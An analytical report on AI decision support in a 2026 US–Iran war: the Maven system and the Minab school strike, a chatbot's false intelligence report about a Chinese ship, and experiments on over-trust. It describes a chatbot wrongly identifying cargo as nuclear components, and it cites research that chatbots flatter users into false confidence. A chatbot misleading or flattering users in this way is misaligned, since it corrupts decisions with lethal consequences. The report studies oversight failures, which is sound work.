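Even lasting aversion would not necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky is more concerned about the number of lawful targets that software can produce. Suppose a headquarters' analysts propose 100 targets in a given period and its officers approve 80. If software then proposes 1,000 targets in the same period and the officers distrust it enough to approve only 60%, they will reject targets at twice the previous rate but approve 600 strikes instead of 80.

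## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the Minab school

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran involved the volume of strikes that worries Shereshevsky. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned its campaign with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Centcom hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of them, on 28 February, was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation count over-reliance on AI among the causes. Other people familiar with the campaign blame an old mistake in a human-compiled target list, which could have led to the same strike without Maven.

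### From sensor data to a recommended target

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, lists satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports among them. Fusing such data means linking everything that refers to the same object. If a drone films a truck and a radar detects something at the same spot, the user sees one truck on a map with both pieces of evidence attached, instead of having to compare two screens.

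In one demonstration, the screen showed an overhead image of parked vehicles with their measurements and coordinates. With a few clicks, the presenter could move one of the vehicles into a targeting workflow and choose whether the software should prioritize speed, distance or munitions. A map then showed the expected blast radius, and after another click or two the strike went ahead. The presenter said that this had once taken hours. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

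A building that has been on file for years reaches a strike list by a different route. According to Defense One, staff keep it in a target database, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for individual units. Maven can help them rank and select entries that someone has already labelled as military. Image recognition is at fault if Maven classifies a parked bus as a missile launcher, but it may have played no part if Maven ranks a building highly because an analyst labelled it a naval base ten years ago.

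### Wide use before official status

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. US forces tried the technology early on in Somalia. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the casualty-recording group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm increased when US forces introduced the technology, and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The timing does not prove that the software caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for them can change in the same period.

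Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reports that, in exercises, about 20 people using the system matched the output of a targeting cell of about 2,000. Each of the 20 would handle a hundred times as many targets. If everyone works 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets, 2,000 people can give each target 24 hours of work, while 20 people can give it about 14 minutes. The software does some of what the other 1,980 people did, so the loss of scrutiny is smaller than these figures suggest. But some of those people may have noticed mistakes that weren't their job to find, and comparing output would not reveal that loss.

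By February 2024 Centcom was using Maven in combat. US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that month, and Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that machine learning had helped identify them. Airwars calls this the US military's first such public statement about individual strikes.

Maven became a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding, only in March 2026. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed the memo granting this status and pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt the system by September. By then, Centcom had been using Maven in combat for at least two years and had already begun its campaign against Iran. According to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in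 Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target, so the figure is better evidence of how widely Centcom used Maven than of how much Maven influenced each decision.

The memo made the software official but does not seem to have delegated any decisions to it. Defense One noted in March that policy still required people to select every target. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that AI cut processes from hours or days to seconds but that a human always made the final decision.

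Once a headquarters depends on a tool, withdrawing it is hard. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. DefenseScoop reported early in the war that the military was using both in Iran, although the Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about terms of use. Anthropic sued. The Pentagon probably couldn't easily manage without a supplier it kept using after calling it a risk. This is only modest evidence of dependence, though, because any large organisation would need more than a few weeks to replace such software, and this one was at war.

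### The strike and the death toll

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but there is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that, within days, two US officials told Reuters that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. Officials involved in the internal investigation later said that some Pentagon personnel had known within hours. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, an independent weapons inspector said that fragments photographed at the site all appeared to come from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have.

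A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was "the intended point of impact". If so, Centcom was mistaken about what the building was, and the missiles were not meant for a barracks next door. The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, though the mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Cooper had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise-missile base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Guards did have a compound beside the school, but commercial satellite images show walls between the two and separate entrances.

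Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 180. The most detailed comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who gave a final count of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists these as 120 students, 26 teachers, the unborn child of a teacher, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg's count is more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials had earlier claimed between 168 and 180, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), and Klare still put the toll at over 170 in May. The prosecutor's total seems the most credible Iranian figure, partly because he itemised it and partly because officials who wanted to exaggerate would have had little reason to lower the number. In March the US government had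 not confirmed any toll.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that a fence went up between them between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One. Builders appear to have finished the new walls and entrances by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. By 2019 a US intelligence analyst had noticed the changes and logged remarks about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The site kept its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

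That database's weaknesses predate Maven. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the American target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the Minab strike was seven years old. If that is right, the picture dated from about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there, so its age would be only part of the explanation. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or perhaps reviewers saw a base because they expected one, given the real base next door. The public accounts do not describe what the reviewers saw.

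Centcom had later chances to catch the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual practice for deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and reviewers check each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one here.

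It is also unclear whether Centcom used vetting, the optional check of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site, though they might have missed the error too. Cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and officials said there had also been a decision not to involve them in the planning.

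The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and officials said that its order shortened the time for finalising targets. Cooper described the opening of the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Harding puts the total at 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, so the average fell to roughly 450 a day after the first day. Time pressure may explain why nobody rechecked the site in February, but not why nobody had corrected the record in the seven years since the analyst noticed the changes.

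### What Maven contributed

Albergotti's sources, who spoke less than three weeks after the strike, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters had found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. But software finds such a listing only if someone sets it to look, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that Maven ran such a search for this site.

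The Bloomberg investigation came six months later and relied on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, so it is better evidence of what happened inside Centcom, although the officials are unnamed and the inquiry's report is unpublished. The officials agree with Albergotti that the error began in the old record. They add that staff entered the site into Maven with its classification uncorrected, and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They do not say whether an algorithm ranked the site or people chose it while using Maven.

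Claude's role is even less clear. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Centcom struck roughly 1,000. No public account says that Claude proposed the school, and the two figures may match only because different reports have used the same number for different things. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) also notes that the reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack the school.

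The table sets out the ways in which the software could have contributed, and the records that would settle each one.

| Possible contribution | Public evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Maven first identified the site as military | None. The classification appears to be years older than Maven's use in Iran | The history of the database entry |
| Maven ranked the site for the first day | Unnamed officials say it emerged as a recommended target | A log showing who or what set the ranking |
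| Claude proposed the site | None that concerns this site | Claude's inputs and outputs during planning |
| Staff assumed Maven had checked the record | Unnamed officials say some staff expected it to flag stale data | Interviews with those who handled this file |
| Maven left less time for people to notice the error | Officials say that much of the work on target lists took minutes when it used to take hours | Time spent on this file, compared with earlier campaigns |

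### Automation bias or an old mistake

If Centcom had planned the war without Maven but with the same database, the site would still have been listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Guards' naval division was high on Centcom's list, so the site could easily have been a first-day target. Reviewers who had an old label and no comparison of images would have had little reason to object. The strike is not in itself evidence of automation bias, because all of this could have happened without anyone trusting a machine too much.

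According to the officials, some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials could not explain why personnel expected this. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

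An officer who approves a target because Maven has raised no warning makes something like an omission error. The aid in Skitka's experiment announced most events, so the lack of an alert was fairly good evidence that nothing had happened. But if Maven was not built to check for out-of-date records, the lack of a warning did not indicate whether a record was current. If 5% of all records were out of date, 5% of those without a warning would have been too. An officer with calibrated trust would therefore have given the lack of a warning no weight.

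The belief may have arisen because software that gathers 150 inputs into one picture looks as though it has compared them with each other. If most of the records were correct, staff would have seen little sign that nobody was checking them. This is speculation, but it fits the laboratory findings on complacency.

Whether the belief contributed to this strike depends on whether someone would otherwise have checked the school, which the published accounts do not establish. It is also unclear whether the loss of time contributed. Staff used to spend hours preparing a target list, and they might have noticed the painted walls while doing so. But they spent part of that time judging how well each target fitted the aims of the operation, and a planner can do that carefully without checking whether a site is still a naval base.

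If the officials are right, institutional over-trust describes Minab better than automation bias does. Centcom's schedule left little time for checking, it had lost most of its civilian-harm specialists, and some staff thought the software was doing a check that its maker says was not the company's job. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suggests that over-reliance may have led to civilian deaths in both Gaza and Iran, and discusses a mistaken report about a Chinese ship as another case, but he thinks outdated data probably caused the school strike.

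Maven could also have made such a strike more likely just by making a longer target list possible. Suppose that two in every 1,000 entries in the database are civilian buildings with old military labels, and that reviewers catch half of them however long the list is. With 100 targets on the first day, there is about a one in ten chance of hitting such a building. With 1,000 targets, planners should expect to hit about one.

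### After the strike

Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Centcom. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by mid-October the main report had been nearly complete for several months, but that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft would also seek to compel its release. Until the report is released, outsiders cannot compare the officials' accounts with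 its findings.

Palantir has changed Maven. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the software can now re-review the intelligence behind a target, looking for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but does not show how many stale records the software examined and passed. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

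The new feature gives staff something closer to the check that some of them wrongly thought they already had. It will help most if they keep checking records themselves. Suppose staff catch 50% of stale records by hand and the software independently catches 80%. Together they would catch 90%. If staff stopped checking because they relied on the software, the total would fall to 80%, which is still better than the 50% they caught by hand. But if the software caught only 40%, relying on it alone would be worse than checking by hand.

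The software's success rate will depend on the data it can access. To catch the error in the school's entry, it would have needed the analyst's remarks from 2019, a recent satellite image or a public map. Checking the main database alone would not have saved the school, because the entry was wrong but could have been internally consistent. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want to connect the separate intelligence systems, and that an automated check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

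## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war as the Minab episode, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an official intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The error began with a chatbot and people passed it on in the report, whereas the error at Minab began in a record that people had compiled. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

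### From a manifest to a boarding party

An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees American special forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on open-source material and classified signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

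Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that two of the four people familiar with the episode who spoke to CNN said armed personnel were preparing to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and cancelled the operation.

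The accounts differ on how the chatbot got the signals intelligence, which affects how one judges the analyst. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes the chatbot as fusing open-source intelligence with signals intelligence from government holdings. The Indian Express writes that the analyst fed it both. If the analyst supplied the signals intelligence, they had the evidence at hand and could have compared it with the answer, so the error would be closer to disregarding contrary evidence. If the chatbot retrieved it, the analyst may never have seen it, and the error would be closer to not looking for contrary evidence.

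The wording of the question may also have mattered, though none of the accounts gives it. Defense One describes a Princeton paper which found that chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users gives people false confidence. An analyst who asked whether the cargo could be meant for nuclear weapons might have been more likely to be told that it could than one who asked what the cargo was.

### One story and many retellings

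All public information about the episode seems to come from CNN's anonymous sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's requests for comment. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions a separate request to the Defense Department, but no reply. The outlets that followed up the story mention no official confirmation, denial or inquiry.

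CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. This may not matter much, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying, which matters more because one source's description of the report as "entirely false" could mean that the cargo was harmless or only that nothing in the intelligence pointed to nuclear weapons.

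The many articles about the ship therefore amount to one source, and some of them exaggerate it. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to "nuclear arms on board", although the intelligence report apparently mentioned only components. Four people described the same events, which is decent evidence that they happened, but some of the four may have learned of them from the same briefing. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about what China would have done.

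### What the standard format hid

The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. The commanders received what Ynetnews calls the kind of document they are "accustomed to treating as a reliable source", apparently with no sign that its main claim came from a chatbot. If they had seen the chatbot's answer on the analyst's screen, they would have known where it came from and could have read the question and asked another.

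Readers can normally trust a document in a standard format because the analyst who wrote it has usually read and weighed the sources. But AI can produce the same format when nobody has done that work. It also removes a useful warning, since hastily written reports used to look hastily written.

Suppose analysts write 900 of 1,000 reports themselves and are right 95% of the time. The other 100 repeat a chatbot's unchecked answers, which are right 70% of the time. Overall, 92.5% of the reports are correct. A reader who can't tell which reports came from the chatbot, and gives every report that much trust, will be right on average but will trust the chatbot's reports far too much. If the chatbot's share grew to half, only 82.5% of the reports would be correct, but they would look the same as before.

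These readers probably did not show automation bias, although they fit its literal definition by relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warranted. They did not know that the output was automated, so no belief about computers can explain why they accepted it. They would probably have accepted the same mistake from a human analyst, because they trusted their own institution's product. Institutional over-trust is a better description, because the organisation let unchecked chatbot output circulate in a form that its members had good reason to trust.

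The chatbot's mistake gained authority once it was in a document that readers associated with human analysts. The reverse happened on the Vincennes, where people took a sailor's mistaken identification more seriously after it was in the ship's computer.

Hiding the chatbot's role may have made readers less careful. In the Israeli experiments by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when they believed the intelligence came from human officers. If American commanders are similar, they would have doubted this report more had they known it relied on a chatbot. Israeli intelligence reports also left out the role of software, according to The Washington Post's sources.

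### Experiments with chatbots

The analyst, unlike the commanders, knew that the answer came from a chatbot. Recent experiments suggest that accepting it was fairly ordinary behaviour.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint from the Wharton School, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to a chatbot, a version of ChatGPT, could consult it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one to each problem, with a short explanation.

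In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. Across all the experiments the figure was 73%. This seems to be the source of the "3/4" that *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites in an argument about military AI. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

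The table shows results from the first and third experiments. In the third, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| Condition | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when it was set to be right | Correct when it was set to be wrong | Wrong advice rejected, when consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
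| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

The 73% figure is too high as a measure of how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, averaged over all the problems, including the 47% on which people didn't consult it. If it affected only the problems on which they consulted it, it caused about 27 extra wrong answers per 100 consultations. People followed its wrong advice in 80 of every 100 consultations, so in about 53 of those 80 they would probably have been wrong without it. Alberdi et al. made a similar objection about medical software.

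Shaw and Nave describe their finding as "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they measure this by people's final answers, so they also count anyone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing. Defense One applied the study to military analysts and wrote that users rely on AI "even when they know it's wrong", which the experiments do not show.

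Press accounts have also overstated the effect of time pressure. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had 30 seconds for each problem. People followed wrong advice about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%), but the share of cases in which they rejected the advice and found the right answer fell from about 18% to 6%. According to Gupta, the limit made the odds of giving in to a wrong chatbot, as opposed to overruling it, about three times as high. The paper does report an odds ratio of 3.19, but this compares following the advice with correct rejections alone, so it rose mainly because correct rejections became rare. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 9.88. A hurried analyst might therefore be no more inclined to believe a chatbot, but less able to work out a better answer.

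Payment and feedback together roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, but they were still about 19 points less accurate with a faulty chatbot than with no chatbot. Intelligence analysts also rarely learn within seconds whether they were right, and some never find out.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) is less open to the objection about tempting answers. Its participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and were allowed to decline. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, which includes an interview with the co-author Valerio Capraro, gives the main figures. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. Across the conditions, access to AI cut correct answers from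 27.5% to 9.2%, and the paper reports that AI advice nearly doubled confidence. Financial stakes made people more cautious but did not remove the effect.

The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so these figures do not measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. But the result is closely relevant to the ship report, because a manifest can be too vague to show what a cargo is for. The analyst's best answer may have been "unknown", and these experiments suggest that people give that answer much less often when a chatbot offers a more definite one.

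Neither study tested intelligence analysts, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that theirs covers one kind of problem and a single session. Training might make analysts more careful than these participants, while pressure to publish might make them less careful. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, mentions veteran intelligence officials who think AI has pushed analysts to work faster and that this leads to mistakes. Some of these officials broadly support the military's use of AI, which makes their worry more persuasive. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools, but the experiments did not test this.

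### What stopped the operation

Officials caught the error by checking the intelligence behind the report. Rereading the report would probably not have helped, because a false report can be clear and consistent. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with the discovery. Their experience may have helped them see that the manifest did not support the claim, or they may have been the first people to check it.

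The public accounts do not explain what prompted the check. If staff always examine the sources before boarding a ship, the safeguard worked, and the operation was less of a near miss than the headlines suggest. If the check happened only because one official had doubts, the boarding could easily have gone ahead. TechRadar points out that it is also unknown what checks the report passed before reaching the people preparing the operation.

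If the ship really had been carrying nuclear-weapons components, waiting for a full review might have let it reach port, so starting to prepare may have been reasonable. Commanders can get aircraft and boarding teams ready while someone checks the evidence, as long as the check finishes before they act. The more obvious failure was that the report had already gone out across the military without anyone catching the error.

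A claim about nuclear weapons on a Chinese ship was also unusually likely to attract scrutiny. Officials would have had much less reason to check a report that a warehouse held spare parts for drones. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, and entered tens of millions of prompts in five months. Most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence. But if even one in a million led to a false claim in a report that others relied on, there would be dozens of such reports.

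Checking a summary against its sources catches a mistake only if the sources are more accurate than the summary. The underlying intelligence on the ship seems to have been more accurate, since it was good enough to expose the chatbot's mistake. At Minab, however, the mistake was in the main database itself.

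## How recommendations gain authority that nobody gave them

In both the Minab strike and the Chinese ship episode, people acted on a finding that seemed to have been checked already. The Patriot crew in 2003 and, by their own accounts, some Israeli officers in Gaza did much the same. No public evidence shows that anyone ordered American staff to accept the Minab target or the report about the ship without checking them.

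One explanation is that a system's output gains de facto authority in small steps, most of which seem reasonable at the time. The table divides this process into six steps, drawn from accident research and the cases themselves, and shows how well the public record supports each.

| Step | Patriot | Gaza | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output comes first and frames people's judgement | Yes | Yes, by officers' accounts | An old human label did, and Maven's part is unclear | Yes, by CNN's sources |
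| Staff count unchallenged outputs as successes | Probably, after 1991 | Partly, but staff also checked a sample | Possible, but unproven | No evidence |
| The system's output sets the pace | No, incoming missiles did | Yes, with pressure from commanders | Partly, along with a political order | Only general complaints about haste |
| Rejecting costs more than accepting | Yes, in automatic mode | Argued but not shown | No evidence | No evidence |
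| Staff and skills for the alternative shrink | Yes | Yes | Yes, but apparently not because of Maven | No evidence |
| Rules later ratify the practice | Yes | No, approval reportedly came early | Only for the software itself | No evidence |

The table omits the Vincennes because people, not the ship's computer, misidentified the aircraft and reported that it was descending.

### The output comes first

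A reviewer who opens a file with a recommendation at the top approaches the decision differently from one who opens the raw intelligence. Amoroso and colleagues explain the difference with two ideas from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. One is anchoring, in which a person's conclusion stays close to the first answer they saw. The other is a tendency to build a story from the information in view and neglect what is missing. The reviewer can see the list of targets but has to work to put together the case against any of them.

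*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* distinguishes three stages at which a mistake can occur: deciding what makes someone a lawful target, classifying a particular person, and identifying and locating that person. Someone who receives a name that software has already rated may think only about the last stage. For suspected junior militants in Gaza, the reported check on the target's sex did not examine the decisions made in the first two stages.

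An article in JUSTICE, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, defends the Israeli procedures partly by arguing that they confine AI to intelligence gathering, early in a target's "life cycle". Later stages add corroboration and legal review, which could catch many errors if the reviewers use other evidence. But using the software early also gives it more influence over what everyone else examines.

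The Gaza and Patriot cases document this step well. Lavender's ratings determined whose files officers opened, and the Patriot crew saw a missile symbol before they had any view of their own. In the ship case, framing happened twice, since the chatbot's answer shaped the analyst's report, which then shaped the commanders' plans. Minab is a weaker example because people had, years earlier, applied the label that made the school look like a military site.

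The aircraft-identification experiments did not test this step, because participants always answered before seeing any advice. To measure the effect of the order, researchers would have to show the advice to some cadets before they answered and to others afterward.

### Counting silence as success

Suppose a headquarters has acted on 100 recommendations, and someone has verified each one against ground truth and found it correct. The system's true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of 100 correct outputs in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%.

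If staff verified only ten of the 100 recommendations and heard nothing about the other 90, only those ten count as evidence. Even if all ten were correct, the error rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%, because a system with that error rate would still get ten in a row right about 5% of the time. That limit would stay the same after 1,000 approvals if staff had still checked only ten. To bring it down to 1%, they would have to verify about 300 outputs without finding a mistake.

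These figures hold only if staff chose the ten at random. If they checked the targets that were easiest to check, such as vehicles in open ground, the record is even weaker evidence about the other targets.

A headquarters that counts all 100 recommendations as correct will think it has shown the error rate to be below 3%, when it has only shown that the rate is below 26%. The laboratory studies explain complacency in terms of attention, which accounts for one person looking less often. Here the fault is in how the organisation keeps its records, so even a newly arrived officer who pays perfect attention will inherit the wrong figure.

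The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had relied on past success in a similar way before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Flexible rings called O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online review of accident research, reports that the design goal was zero joint failures, yet 14 of the 24 earlier flights had damaged the O-rings. None of the damage led to an accident, and managers signed waivers to keep flying. On an unusually cold launch day the seals failed completely, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people became so used to violations of their own safety rules that they no longer saw them as violations.

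The calculation for target recommendations also applies here. Twenty-four flights without a disaster are consistent with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. That estimate assumes the next flight would be like the earlier ones, but the cold made it different.

NASA's engineers could see the damage, but a target reviewer may never see any sign of a mistake. So Vaughan's idea best fits cases where people knew about a weakness and carried on. Several Israeli officers knew of Lavender's 10% error rate, and the American target database had contained very old entries for years.

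The Patriot missile system offers the best evidence that an armed force treated the absence of obvious failures as success. The Army trusted the system's automatic mode more after 1991, despite reports of near misses. The evidence from Gaza is mixed, since staff did verify one early sample, and it is only speculation that the same thing happened in the Minab case.

### When output sets the pace

When software proposes targets faster than people can check them, a headquarters can add reviewers, let targets wait or shorten each review. If 1,000 recommendations arrive for 20 reviewers on a ten-hour shift, the reviewers have 200 working hours between them, or an average of 12 minutes per recommendation if nobody takes a break.

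If a proper check takes an hour, the reviewers can finish 200 of the system's 1,000 recommendations in a shift, and the other 800 must wait. But if the commander wants a decision on all 1,000 by the end of the shift, 12 minutes per check becomes the standard, although nobody ever judged that 12 minutes was enough. If a software update then doubles the list, the standard drops to six minutes.

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a general version of this process in 1997. In his model, pressure to produce and the wish to reduce workload push people towards the edge of safe performance. They feel both pressures every day, but the edge is hard to find until there is an accident. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, adds that organisations can easily measure goals such as punctuality but find it much harder to measure how much they have "borrowed from safety".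 For example, a targeting staff can report the number of targets it approved each evening more easily than how carefully it examined them.

The best-documented case of this step is Gaza, where officers described pressure to produce more targets and one said his unit felt judged by its output. Amoroso and colleagues go further and write that commanders rewarded a higher acceptance rate, but the officer's account supports only the claim that they rewarded generating targets.

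Patriot does not fit, because the speed of incoming missiles determines how long operators have to decide. Amoroso and colleagues discuss nuclear early warning as another case where time is short for reasons outside anyone's control. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and advocates of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more of that time to think. However, a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so someone has to verify the warning. If the software saves three minutes and verification takes five, leaders have two minutes less to think.

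At Minab the two kinds of pressure are harder to separate. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and Maven helped make one that large possible. Human Rights Watch argues that when a party to a conflict deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets, the lack of time cannot excuse failing to take the precautions the law requires. That seems right where the commander could have attacked fewer targets on the first day.

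### Why saying yes is easier

Accepting a recommendation normally finishes the task, while rejecting it may mean writing a justification or finding another target. Suppose a reviewer has 50 recommendations to get through in a shift, and an acceptance takes five minutes while a documented rejection takes 45. Eight rejections and 42 acceptances take nine and a half hours. A ninth rejection would take her past the end of the shift, so if more than eight recommendations are wrong, she cannot reject them all in time, however sceptical she is.

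Amoroso and colleagues take their point about personal blame for overriding a system from a 2014 chapter on the ethics of AI by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reason about a decision-maker's incentives and do not measure what officers do.

The military evidence is mixed. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that in Patriot's automatic mode, the battery fired if the crew did nothing, and operators had only ten seconds to veto an engagement. This made it far easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it. Yet after the loss of the F/A-18, the Army's board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to override the system. The Army might have treated him even more harshly if he had aborted an engagement with a real missile and people had died, but no such case appears in the record. The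 public accounts of Gaza, Minab and the ship do not describe anyone suffering consequences for rejecting a recommendation either.

Cummings argues that accepting a recommendation is easier partly because a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which distances users from the consequences of their actions and lets them feel that the computer made the decision. Her example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it. But if its recommendations kept proving accurate, Cummings writes, overworked staff could start treating them as the default, and the system would in effect be deciding when to withdraw life support.

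This is very close to the process that critics fear in targeting, but Cummings presents it as something that could happen and gives no evidence that it did. Her support for the moral buffer comes from other settings. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which, by her account, 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to someone they could see, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight. She also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

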